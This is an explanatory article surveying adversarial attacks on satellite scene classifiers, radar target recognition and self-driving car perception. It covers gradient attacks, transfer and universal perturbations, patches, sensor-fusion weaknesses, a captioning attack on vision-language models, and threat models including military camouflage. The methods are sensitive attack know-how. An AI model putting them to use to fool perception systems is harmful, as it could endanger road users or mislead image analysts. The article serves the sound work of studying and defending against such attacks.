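# Adversarial attacks on satellite, imaging-radar and self-driving perception: threat models and defences

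## How satellites, imaging radars and self-driving cars perceive, and how they can be misled

An adversarial attack on a perception system is a change made to its input to cause a wrong answer. The systems covered here are neural networks, which are programs with many numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. These networks classify satellite images by land use, identify vehicles and ships in radar images, and locate other road users around a self-driving car.

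Research on these attacks began with ordinary photographs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) followed up on an earlier discovery by Szegedy and others that a classifier that does well on its test set can misclassify a picture that looks, to people, identical to one it gets right. Networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered picture.

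In satellites and cars, a long chain of physical steps separates the scene from the numbers that reach the network. Attackers differ in which steps they can tamper with, and a change that works at one step may fail if introduced at another, because later steps can alter it before it reaches the network.

### Optical satellites

An optical satellite carries a passive sensor, which measures sunlight reflected from the ground. According to NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?*, snow reflects up to 90% of incoming solar radiation and the ocean about 6%. Reflection also varies with wavelength, so the sensor measures several wavelength ranges, or bands, separately and produces one number per pixel for each band. An 8-bit file allows 256 values, from 0 to 255, and cannot record differences smaller than one step.

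The air scatters and absorbs some of the sunlight on its way down to the ground and again on its way back up to the satellite. NASA's *Landsat 9 Atmospheric Correction* describes how scientists estimate both effects from physics and the weather at the time. For the older Landsat satellites, the correction software uses data on water vapour, ozone, aerosols and terrain height, according to the United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Reflectance*. The result is an estimate of how much light the ground itself reflected. USGS cautions users against pixels with a high-aerosol flag and warns that the cloud mask can mistake leftover ice on unusually warm ground for cloud.

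A pattern painted on a roof changes before it reaches the network. Haze alters its colours, image correction alters them again, and a pixel 30 metres across averages the whole roof with the street. An attacker who edits the finished image file avoids these changes.

The last step is labelling, and in scene classification the network assigns one label, such as airport or forest, to a whole overhead image. Developers seldom train such a network from scratch. They usually take one already trained on millions of everyday photographs, keep most of its layers, and retrain only the last one or two on overhead images, as *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes. This requires fewer labelled images and less computing time, but it also means that anyone can download a large part of the finished system.

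### Imaging radar

Radar illuminates a scene with its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. It sends out a pulse and records the strength and delay of the echo. Sharp images are difficult to get because the beam spreads by an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's length. In an example from NASA's *Get to Know SAR*, a 10-centimetre wave from a 10-metre antenna spreads by a hundredth of a radian, which makes the beam 10 kilometres wide on the ground from an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. A longer antenna would help, but according to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, capturing 10-metre detail at a 5-centimetre wavelength would require one about 4,250 metres long.

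Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) gets round this by sending pulses as it moves, so that every point on the ground returns many echoes. The distance from the radar to a given point first shrinks and then grows, and each change shifts the echo's phase (the wave's position within its cycle). A computer uses the known flight path to calculate the sequence of shifts that a point at any given place should produce. It then undoes those shifts and adds up the echoes, so that contributions from the chosen point reinforce one another while those from elsewhere largely cancel. Repeating this for every point produces a focused image. In the example from NASA, the 10-metre antenna then performs like one 10 kilometres long, with a theoretical resolution of 5 metres along the flight path. Across the path, the radar can separate two objects that lie more than half a pulse width apart.

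The resulting image differs from a photograph in several ways. Calm water appears black because it reflects the pulse away from the radar. Tall objects seem to lean towards the sensor. A corner reflector, a set of metal plates at right angles, sends the energy straight back and appears as a very bright spot. Buildings and bridges contain many corners that have the same effect. The whole image is also covered in speckle, a grainy pattern that arises because each pixel mixes the echoes of many small objects. Speckle looks like random noise, but it recurs if the radar repeats the pass under identical conditions.

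A vehicle in a radar image is largely a cluster of bright spots. Each comes from a scattering centre, a point or edge that returns a strong echo. Which centres dominate depends on the aspect angle, the direction from which the radar illuminates the target. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that even relatively small changes in compass direction or viewing steepness can change the dominant centres. Two images of one vehicle may therefore differ more than images of two different vehicles. This makes it harder to build a recogniser, and also harder to attack one, because the attacker may not know the angle of the next pass.

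Automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that names the object, first finds candidate regions in a large scene, then discards false alarms, and finally assigns a class. Many experiments start at the last stage, with small images already cropped around a vehicle. The classic collection, MSTAR, holds 14,557 airborne radar images of ten types of vehicle. Recent methods score so highly on it that Zhou and colleagues regard it as close to saturated, and they add that its limited range of conditions may not reflect the difficulty of real recognition. For the same reason, success on MSTAR may not show that an attack would work in practice.

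### Self-driving cars

Many self-driving cars combine three kinds of sensor, each of which measures something that the others measure badly. Cameras deliver dense, colourful images from which a network can read signs and tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. LiDAR supplies that. It emits short laser pulses and times their return; since the light travels out and back, the distance is

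$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the delay. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the object about 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts it by 15 centimetres. Many such pulses in many directions give a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor reports. The points thin out with range, so a distant pedestrian may amount to a handful of them. Vehicle radar also reports points, far fewer and with coarser angles, but it measures speed directly and copes better with rain and fog. Because LiDAR and radar both rely on returning signals, they are open to spoofing, in which an attacker sends false signals that the sensor processes as real returns.

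Sensor fusion combines these measurements into one estimate of what surrounds the car, and it can happen at different stages of processing. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. For instance, the software might give each LiDAR point the colour of the corresponding camera pixel, then pass the coloured point cloud to a single network. In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network layers, which turn its data into features (intermediate numerical descriptions of the scene). Later layers merge the features, often on a common map viewed from above, and detect objects from the merged features. Late fusion detects objects separately for each sensor, then uses a rule to match the resulting lists.

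The stage at which a system fuses its sensor data affects how an attacker can fool it. In late fusion, if the rule accepts an object that any sensor reports, fooling one sensor is enough to create a phantom car. Requiring two sensors to agree prevents a single fooled sensor from doing this, but in a car with only two sensors, blinding either one then removes a real car from the list of detected objects. Early and mid-level fusion have no such explicit rule. Instead, training determines how much each sensor counts, and a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into features that all the later layers share. The number of sensors alone therefore does not determine how many an attacker has to fool. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, list the fragility of fused perception among the field's overlooked problems and note that perception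 errors carry over into planning and action.

### Adversarial perturbations

To define an attack precisely, write the input as a list of numbers $x$, the correct label as $y$ and the network's parameters as $\theta$. Training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the network gives the right label with confidence, and adjusts $\theta$ to bring it down. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to drive the loss up. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for

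$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \qquad \text{for example with } S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The change $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. The example on the right allows every input value to change by at most $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a person would still give the picture its original label, so the network's new label is an error. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

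Realism depends mostly on the choice of $S$. For a photograph, a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel is a reasonable approximation of what a person would not notice. The same limit poorly describes what someone could do to a radar image by placing metal on the ground, which might change a few pixels drastically and leave the rest unchanged.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximately solves the problem in one step. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising each input value would raise or lower the loss. Calculating it is a routine part of training and takes little compute. FGSM then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

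Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from random points in the set, 100,000 times for each of several test images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they did not rule out isolated worse cases. PGD is a hard test, but withstanding it does not give a network a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change alters the output.

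The same formula describes adversarial training, a defence that runs the attack during training and adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low on the attacked inputs.

### A worked example

A linear model shows how tiny changes to an image can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a program multiplies each input value of an image by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image an airport if the total is positive. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, so it has $n = 256 \times 256 \times 3 = 196{,}608$ values. Suppose also that the values range from 0 to 1, the weights have a mean absolute size of $m = 0.001$, and an image of an airport scores 2, comfortably above zero.

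The attacker may move each value by $\varepsilon = 4/255$, or four brightness steps in an 8-bit file. The worst direction is to lower every value with a positive weight and raise every value with a negative one. Each product then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight, and Goodfellow and colleagues give the total as

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = \frac{4}{255} \times 0.001 \times 196{,}608 \approx 3.08.$$

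The score drops from 2 to about −1.08 and the airport is gone. Three steps per value would have sufficed. (The sum ignores pixels already so close to black or white that they cannot move the full distance.)

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker chose at random whether to move each value up or down by $4/255$, most of the effects would cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically shift by about 0.007, less than 1/400 of the shift from the deliberate change. A classifier can therefore tolerate a grainy sensor and still be fooled by an attack that alters each pixel no more than the grain does.

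The number of inputs matters just as much. For a 64 by 64 image with the same mean weight, the worst-case shift is only 0.19. The comparison is a little unfair because a model trained on smaller images might well have larger weights.

Experiments confirm the arithmetic for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its attacked images. Adding random noise during training left the error rate near that level, at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the noise, whereas adversarial training of a larger network reduced it to 17.9%.

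FGSM also works on deep networks, but the reason must be more complicated than the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that explanation was enough, arguing that common network designs behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks that divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the explanation held, an image and its FGSM version should share a region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The example above is best taken as showing how small changes accumulate.

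### What attackers know and how researchers score them

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, which an attacker can compute only with the network's parameters. Attacks that use knowledge of the parameters are called white-box, and those made without it are called black-box. An attacker may know every parameter of a satellite operator's network and still have no way to alter its images. The taxonomy of NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, therefore lists attackers' knowledge and capabilities under different headings.

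An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can send it many inputs and study its answers, or design the attack on a surrogate (a stand-in model) and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the unseen target. Building classifiers from public networks exposes them to transfer attacks. Bai and colleagues computed perturbations that strongly excite chosen internal units of a public network, without any knowledge of the overhead-image classifiers that others might build from it. Applied to such classifiers, the perturbations cut accuracy by 48% on the public scene collection UCM and 60% on another, AID. The attacker still had to start from the right public network and be able to write to the image files. *GeoThreat* (2026) has since extended transfer attacks to large vision-language models, which answer questions about satellite images in ordinary text.

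Most perturbations work on only one image, but a universal perturbation works on many, so an attacker can prepare it before the target image exists. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) computed such patterns from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The most vulnerable networks changed their label more than 90% of the time. That figure counts every change of label, whereas the stricter fooling rate counts only inputs that a model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly under it, as a share of all inputs. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. If an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those and changes 6 of the other 10 from one wrong label to another, the strict rate is 45% and the looser one is 51%.

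An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that need not be subtle but must stay within one area. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues placed a sticker on a table, and a well-known classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. They presented the method as working without prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle or the rest of the scene. However, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of ten years of such work, concludes that patches do not fool classifiers consistently in the physical world, because the viewpoint and other conditions change.

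The usual mistake in evaluating a defence is to test it only against attacks that predate it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it. The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. For example, two attacks that each fool 40% of the images, but never the same ones, together fool 80%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the inventors had attempted adaptive tests of their own.

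### Kinds of evidence

Any such number also depends on where in the sensing chain the experimenter intervened. Changing the pixels of a stored image so that its label changes demonstrates a weakness in the network, and a threat from anyone who can write to the file. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is this kind of experiment despite its title. It computes a fog pattern and blends it into satellite images, so the fog looks natural, but nobody has shown that real fog could be made to take that shape. A simulated physical attack uses only changes that someone could make in the world and passes them through a model of the sensor. It can show that an attack is compatible with the physics in the model, but it doesn't account for anything the model leaves out. A field trial with a real object and a real sensor includes the effects that nobody thought to model, but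 only for the site, weather and angles of that day. An attack described as "physical" may not have been tested in the field. Li and colleagues list fourteen attacks on camera-based perception as physical, but their survey gives real-world data as the test material for four of them and only a simulator for another four.

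## Threat models: who can change what, and where

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The table lists the usual assumptions for the three settings, though some studies make different ones.

| Question | Optical satellite analysis | Radar target recognition | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | The owner of the observed site, or an intruder in the image store | Usually the owner of the observed vehicle | A third party at the roadside |
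| Who suffers? | Anyone who relies on the images | The operator of the radar | Passengers and other road users |
| Where does the change enter? | Stored file, object in the scene, or the air between | Stored file, object in the scene, or false radio signals | Object on or near the road, or false signals into a sensor |
| What does the attacker know of the model? | Often the public network behind it, sometimes its answers | Seldom anything directly | Potentially everything, after buying or renting the car |
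| What does the attacker know of the view? | The time of the pass, but not the weather | Often not the aspect angle | The lane and direction of approach |
| How many looks does the system get? | One per pass, over days or months | One per pass, often from different angles | Dozens of frames within seconds |
| Does a person check the result? | Often, for selected images | Perhaps, but people read radar images poorly | Not in time, in a driverless car |

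A perturbation changes the input to a working model, data poisoning corrupts its training examples, and plain jamming blocks a sensor's signal. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on sensor spoofing against cars, drones and other robotic vehicles, leaves out jamming because it gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle perceives and is generally easy to detect.

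### Attackers and victims

The word "attacker" can mislead in radar target recognition, where *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) defines the adversary as the party that wants to protect an object on the ground from recognition, such as an army hiding its vehicles from an invader. The adversary usually controls the object, so it can measure the object, move it and attach things to it long before the radar arrives. Defense One (2025) describes Chinese military writing that proposes coatings and emitters to make one vehicle's radar, heat and visual signals resemble another's.

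The owner of a site may also want to mislead civilian satellite analysis, where the harm can spread further because many customers use the same images. *QUASAR* (2026), which proposes authenticating radar satellites by their signals, lists activities that false radar images could damage, including insurance and commodity markets, disaster response and treaty verification. It also describes a commercial motive, since a false image attributed to a rival's satellite would discredit the rival.

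The standard assumption about attackers of self-driving cars, as Xu and colleagues state it, is that they cannot alter the vehicle's settings or install software and can only change its surroundings or interfere with its sensor data. An attacker might create a phantom obstacle to make the car brake hard on a motorway and cause a rear-end collision, or might try to stop the car from detecting a real obstacle.

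### File access and scene access

Attacks that edit pixels assume that the attacker has full access to the images, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) points out. The paper considers them useful mainly for producing adversarial training examples. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests attacks on software that compares two images of a place and labels what has changed. It likewise describes its digital tests as a "high-access stress test".

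An attacker who can edit the image file could simply paste bare ground over an aircraft. One reason to use a subtle perturbation instead is that a person may also look at the image. The perturbation leaves the aircraft visible, so an analyst has no reason to suspect the file, but the software that counts aircraft misses it. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker has much less reason to be subtle.

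An attacker with scene access changes the physical scene without touching the file. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, consider this the more worrying case for radar because the attacker needs no other access. They report that nobody has yet validated such an attack with a radar in flight. Optical research has a similar gap. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) found that work on adversarial examples ignored physical constraints, and *ColorFD* (2026) still describes physical attacks on overhead object detectors as tested mostly in digital form.

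Some attacks alter the data between the scene and the image file. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* uses fog patterns to represent a change in the air, but only in simulation. *QUASAR* considers an attacker who impersonates a satellite and sends false raw data, which the receiver then turns into a false radar image. This gives the attacker much of the freedom of editing the file without breaking into the ground station. For robots and cars, Li and colleagues list an attack called HitM, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. HitM falls outside the standard roadside threat model because it requires access to the vehicle.

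### Two different problems

File access and scene access lead to different mathematical problems. An attacker with file access faces the problem already set out, which is to find a perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that increases the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ on a finished image $x$. This attacker can use any image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

In the second problem the attacker chooses a change $a$ to the scene, from a set $A$ of feasible changes, and the sensor does the rest. Write $s \oplus a$ for the altered scene and $G_\varphi$ for the whole process that turns a scene into an image under viewing conditions $\varphi$, such as angle and weather. The attacker then looks for

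$$\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\big[\, L(\theta,\, G_\varphi(s \oplus a),\, y) \,\big],$$

the change that gives the highest loss on average over the conditions that might occur. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) puts the requirement in words: a physical attack has to remain effective after the victim's own sensor has imaged it.

An adversarial image computed pixel by pixel is useful in the physical scene only if some feasible change to the scene would make the sensor produce it, and usually none would. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values, and an attacker with file access can set each of them separately. An attacker on the ground who adds four objects, choosing two coordinates and two angles for each, controls only 16 numbers. The images this attacker can produce are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so one computed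 pixel by pixel will almost certainly not be among them.

Radar physics adds a further obstacle, because echoes within a pixel combine as waves. If the ground returns an echo of amplitude 3 and a new object one of amplitude 2, the pixel's amplitude can be anything from 1 to 5, depending on whether the waves oppose or reinforce each other. With a 3-centimetre wavelength, moving the object 7.5 millimetres towards the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, which is enough to switch between the extremes. The object's echo also spreads into neighbouring pixels. Lemeire and colleagues therefore warn that limiting the size of a perturbation, or requiring the image to look similar to the original, does not guarantee that the image is physically possible.

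*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) treats the same gap in general terms. It calls the unwanted by-products of a real change side-effect features. It also proves that a real-world attack is possible only if an attack on the model's numerical input exists, so no change to a scene can produce a misleading image if no such image exists.

That result helps a defender only if the search covered every image that a scene change could produce, and a search limited to a small $\varepsilon$ does not. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses a limit of 16/255. A strong reflector can turn a dark pixel almost white, which is a change about sixteen times as large. A classifier could therefore withstand every perturbation within the limit and still fail when a few bright spots appear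 beside the vehicle.

### What the attacker knows

The assumption that an attacker knows the model is easiest to justify in driving. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, assume full knowledge of the perception software because anyone can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer it, and some driving software is open source. They also assume the attacker can record the chosen stretch of road in advance. For overhead images, *ColorFD* assumes only that the attacker sees the detections the model returns, though this still requires a system that answers strangers' queries.

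Peng and colleagues argue that attackers could not obtain the training data of a military radar recogniser. Attackers do know their own vehicles, however. They can simulate radar images of them, estimating the viewing geometry from a satellite's orbit or an aircraft's signals, and train a surrogate model on the simulations. Against eleven models trained on real measurements, the best average success rate was 79.5% when the surrogate was also trained on real measurements and 42.5% when it was trained only on simulated images. Peng and colleagues then narrowed the gap by improving the surrogate. The experiment assumes realistic knowledge but generous access, because it adds the perturbations to finished images.

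The attacker may also not know the aspect angle. Lemeire and colleagues note that earlier simulated attacks assumed the attacker knew it, and their own method drops that assumption. The assumption is hard to defend because one company alone, ICEYE, was operating 48 radar satellites by June 2025.

### Repeated looks

A car at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres to an obstacle in 3.6 seconds, during which a sensor running at ten frames a second captures 36 frames. If an attack fooled 90% of frames and its failures were independent, it would fool all 36 only about 2% of the time. In practice, failures cluster because neighbouring frames are similar, and the car may not act on one isolated detection. The attack's chance of success could therefore be far higher, and its success rate on single images is a poor guide to it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on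 driving perception, lists short-term evaluation among the field's weaknesses.

Self-driving cars also track objects from frame to frame, which can smooth over a brief error or prolong it. Li and colleagues describe an attack, Tracker Hijacking, that causes a long-lasting tracking failure by perturbing only a few frames.

Satellites image a place less often, but the light, weather and season may change between passes. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of a classifier that receives several images of the same place, although its experiments were purely digital. Repeat passes matter more to an attacker hiding an object than to one faking it, because a hidden vehicle has to stay hidden on every pass, while a decoy only has to be convincing until somebody acts on it.

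### The assumption behind sensor fusion

Many researchers treat fusion as a general defence for self-driving cars. Cao and colleagues point out that this assumes an attacker cannot corrupt all the sensors at the same time. If at least one sensor stays correct, a fusion algorithm could in principle use it to detect or prevent the attack.

That guarantee is limited because the algorithm must also determine which sensor is correct. If the camera shows a clear road and the LiDAR detects an obstacle, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. A third sensor would allow a majority vote, provided that it can detect the object and no two sensors give the same false reading.

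A network trained to combine sensors may rely on the wrong one. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on vehicle LiDAR, describes a study in which a general spoofing attack failed against a fusion model because the camera input corrected the error. The researchers then optimised false LiDAR points to fool fusion models, without altering the camera input, and the models detected a nearby object that did not exist.

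An attacker can defeat fusion either by corrupting every sensor consistently or by corrupting one so that the fusion step accepts its false data. Cao and colleagues chose the first approach because it leaves no correct source for any algorithm to fall back on. Stickers change an object's colours but hardly affect LiDAR, false laser returns had not been shown to fool camera networks, and combining the two would require precise timing. They therefore designed and tested a single object whose shape misleads both the camera and LiDAR. Radar-based emergency braking might still stop the car, but they cite a study in which the systems in popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time.

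Most research does not test the assumption that an attack leaves one sensor unaffected. Khan and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed overwhelmingly attack single sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also disturbs one sensor at a time, to trace how each disturbance passes through the fusion software. Such an experiment assumes that the other sensor is unaffected and measures whether the software benefits from it.

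### Analysts and the Bulletin's threat analysis

An attack has to be less conspicuous if a person will look at the image. Lemeire and colleagues argue that people find radar images hard to interpret, so the victim probably relies on software and the attacker has less need for visual subtlety. Odd bright spots beside a vehicle in a radar image may go unnoticed, whereas a garish pattern on a roof in an optical image would make an analyst curious.

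Analysts cannot look at everything. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, May 2026) lists three limits of manual work: too few trained people, a tendency to overlook faint patterns or unexpected objects, and searches without a clear idea of what to look for. Software helps with these problems, but it may also determine which images a person sees. An analyst may then never see an object that is hidden from the software, but will see a decoy that the software flags.

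Some developers want to automate more of the chain. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports Chinese researchers' claim that their system overcomes obstacles without human intervention. In an example from *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (The Star, 2026), the system splits a request to analyse a port into ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction. A ship missed during detection could distort the traffic prediction. Both articles relay the developers' own claims, which do not establish that anyone acts on the output without checking it.

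The Bulletin article treats arms control as a contest between hiders and seekers in which AI can help either side. It sorts the threats into four types: data poisoning, model evasion, data inference and model extraction. Model evasion is its name for attacks with adversarial perturbations. Data inference extracts secrets about the training data, and model extraction copies a model by querying it repeatedly. An attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate to prepare evasion attacks. Jingjie He adds that adversarial camouflage could in theory create decoys, whose false alarms might overwhelm a monitoring system, especially one that tracks moving objects. The article says that the security implications of such camouflage for satellites still need thorough investigation.

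Its proposed defence has five parts: controlling the quality of data and models and who can access them, building robustness into the models, improving monitoring, sharing knowledge of threats, and managing risk in a way that allows adaptation and recovery. Access control would help against an intruder in the image store, but it cannot stop an attacker from painting a roof or placing metal on the ground, because the satellite's own sensor records those changes in the images it adds to the store.

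## Pixel-level experiments on satellite scene classification

In pixel-level experiments on scene classification, researchers train classifiers on part of a public collection of labelled overhead images, edit the remaining images within a bound, and measure how much accuracy the classifiers lose. The experiments run entirely on a computer, so they are easy to repeat with many networks.

Experiments often use two image collections, UC Merced (UCM) and AID. UCM has 100 images in each of 21 classes, from farmland to tennis courts. Each image is 256 by 256 pixels at about 30 centimetres per pixel, so it covers a square roughly 78 metres across. AID has 10,000 images in 30 classes, and each pixel covers between half a metre and 8 metres of ground across. Some researchers also use NWPU-RESISC45, which has 31,500 images in 45 classes. Without an attack, common networks label between about 85% and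 96% of the test images correctly. A typical limit on the attack is a change of 16/255, or 16 brightness steps, to each pixel value.

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Some report lost accuracy as a share of all test images, while others divide by only the images that the classifier got right before the attack, which gives a higher figure for the same damage.

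### Early results and the UAE-RS benchmark

According to *GeoThreat*, Xu, Du and Zhang made the first systematic assessment of this threat in 2020. They tested attacks meant to produce any wrong label and attacks meant to produce a specific one. Both kinds easily fooled state-of-the-art classifiers, and adversarial images made for one model also worked well against others. In 2021 Chen and colleagues confirmed the weakness across more networks and datasets, for both optical and radar images. Chen's group had also noticed that attacked images tend to be assigned to classes that resemble the correct one, according to *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*.

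UAE-RS, a benchmark that Xu and Ghamisi published in 2022, supplies ready-made adversarial images for testing models. UAE stands for "universal adversarial examples", meaning images that work against many models and tasks, not universal perturbations. To make the images transferable, Xu and Ghamisi mixed images during the attack. According to *GeoThreat*, the mixing takes place in the outputs of the surrogate's intermediate layers. It gives the attack more varied data, so the attack depends less on the quirks of one network.

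### Recent attacks on unseen models

Those quirks are the main obstacle for a black-box attacker, because PGD run on a surrogate exploits whatever raises that network's loss, including details that no other network shares. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by varying the images during the attack. The table compares its method with the attack of Bai and colleagues, with *GeoThreat* and with FogFool, the fog attack from *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*.

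| Study | Bound | Surrogate | Unseen target | Result on the target | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 16/255 | One public network trained on photographs | Scene classifiers built from the same network, or from a different one | Same network: accuracy down about 75 points (UCM) and 80 (AID). Different network: down 48 and 60 | None |
| Liu and colleagues | 16/255 | Each of six networks in turn | The other five | 12% to 100% success, depending on the pair | None in these comparisons |
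| *GeoThreat* | 16/255 | Five public image encoders together | Six vision-language models | 50% to 88% success in changing the caption | None |
| *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* | No fixed limit per pixel | Three networks together | Five others | 52% average success (UCM), 84% (NWPU) | JPEG compression and smoothing, on UCM only |

Liu and colleagues used cropped satellite images of ships and aircraft, so their networks classify objects rather than scenes. At each step, their attack blends a rectangle from another image into part of the attacked image, repeats this with many different rectangles, and averages the gradients. The usual loss becomes nearly flat when a network is highly confident in its answer, so the attack instead lowers the network's raw score for the correct class. A further term rewards perturbations that vary smoothly from pixel to pixel.

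On the ship images, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, plain PGD fooled the five other networks a little over 35% of the time on average. Mixcut, an older attack that stitches images together, reached 77%, and local mixing reached 92%. Success rates varied widely between pairs of networks. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time from ResNet-34 to DenseNet-121. Transfer between two networks could also be much weaker in one direction than the other. From Inception-ResNet-v2 to VGG-19, the attack succeeded only 24% of the time on ships and 12% on aircraft, compared with 53% and 48% in the opposite direction.

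Bai and colleagues used 5,000 everyday photographs, and no overhead images, to optimise universal perturbations that excite chosen units of a public network. When added to satellite images, each perturbation excites the same units in any classifier that has kept the layers containing them. The later layers were trained on normal values, so they then give wrong labels. With twelve units targeted, accuracy fell from above 90% to between 11% and 28% on UCM, and from about 90% to between 5% and 16% on AID. Random guessing would score about 5% on UCM and 3% on AID.

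Using just one randomly chosen unit lowered accuracy by 63 points on UCM and 70 on AID. Choosing twelve strongly related units instead of twelve random ones increased the loss by only about two points, so the attacker needs little insight into the network. Identifying the right public network helps but isn't necessary. The smaller losses of 48 and 60 points came from classifiers built on a different network from the one under attack.

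*GeoThreat* has the more ambitious goal of making a model describe a chosen scene that is not in the picture. Its surrogates are five versions of CLIP, a family of public networks trained to match pictures with text. The attack changes the source image until CLIP's internal summary of it resembles that of a target image, such as a parking lot. It also matches smaller parts of the two images, because a caption depends on details as well as the general scene. In one example, models described parking lots and cars instead of a residential area.

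The researchers tested 500 pairs of images in both directions. A language model scored how similar the caption of the attacked image was to the caption of the target image, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from 2025, was the hardest to mislead, with attack success rates of 50% in one direction and 71% in the other. For GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for satellite images, the rates were between 71% and 75%. The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and a caption just above it may be only partly wrong. But the perturbations moved the descriptions much closer to the target, raising the average similarity from at most 0.17 to between 0.50 and 0.76.

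### Why attacks transfer

The linear airport classifier from the worked example shows how much two models must have in common. The attacker moves each of the $n$ input values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. Suppose the target's weights all have the size $m$, and their signs agree with the surrogate's on a fraction $q$ of the inputs. Changes to those inputs lower the target's score, while changes to the others raise it. Overall, the score falls by

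$$\varepsilon\, m\, n\,(2q - 1).$$

If the signs agree only by chance, $q$ is one half and the attack has no effect. A perturbation bounded by 4/255 can overcome the airport image's score of 2 only if the signs agree on more than 82% of the inputs. With a bound of 16/255, 58% is enough. Two models can therefore differ greatly and still share a weakness if the bound is loose. This may be one reason researchers who study transfer favour 16/255.

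Agreement above chance has several sources. The most obvious is shared layers, as in the classifiers that Bai and colleagues attacked. Similar designs also increase agreement. In their tests on UCM, a perturbation made on ResNet-18 cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the larger ResNet-50 from 94% to 39%, but cut that of one built on VGG-19 only from 91% to 66%. A perturbation made on VGG-11 affected the VGG-19 classifier more, reducing its accuracy to 35% and that of the ResNet-50 classifier to 64%.

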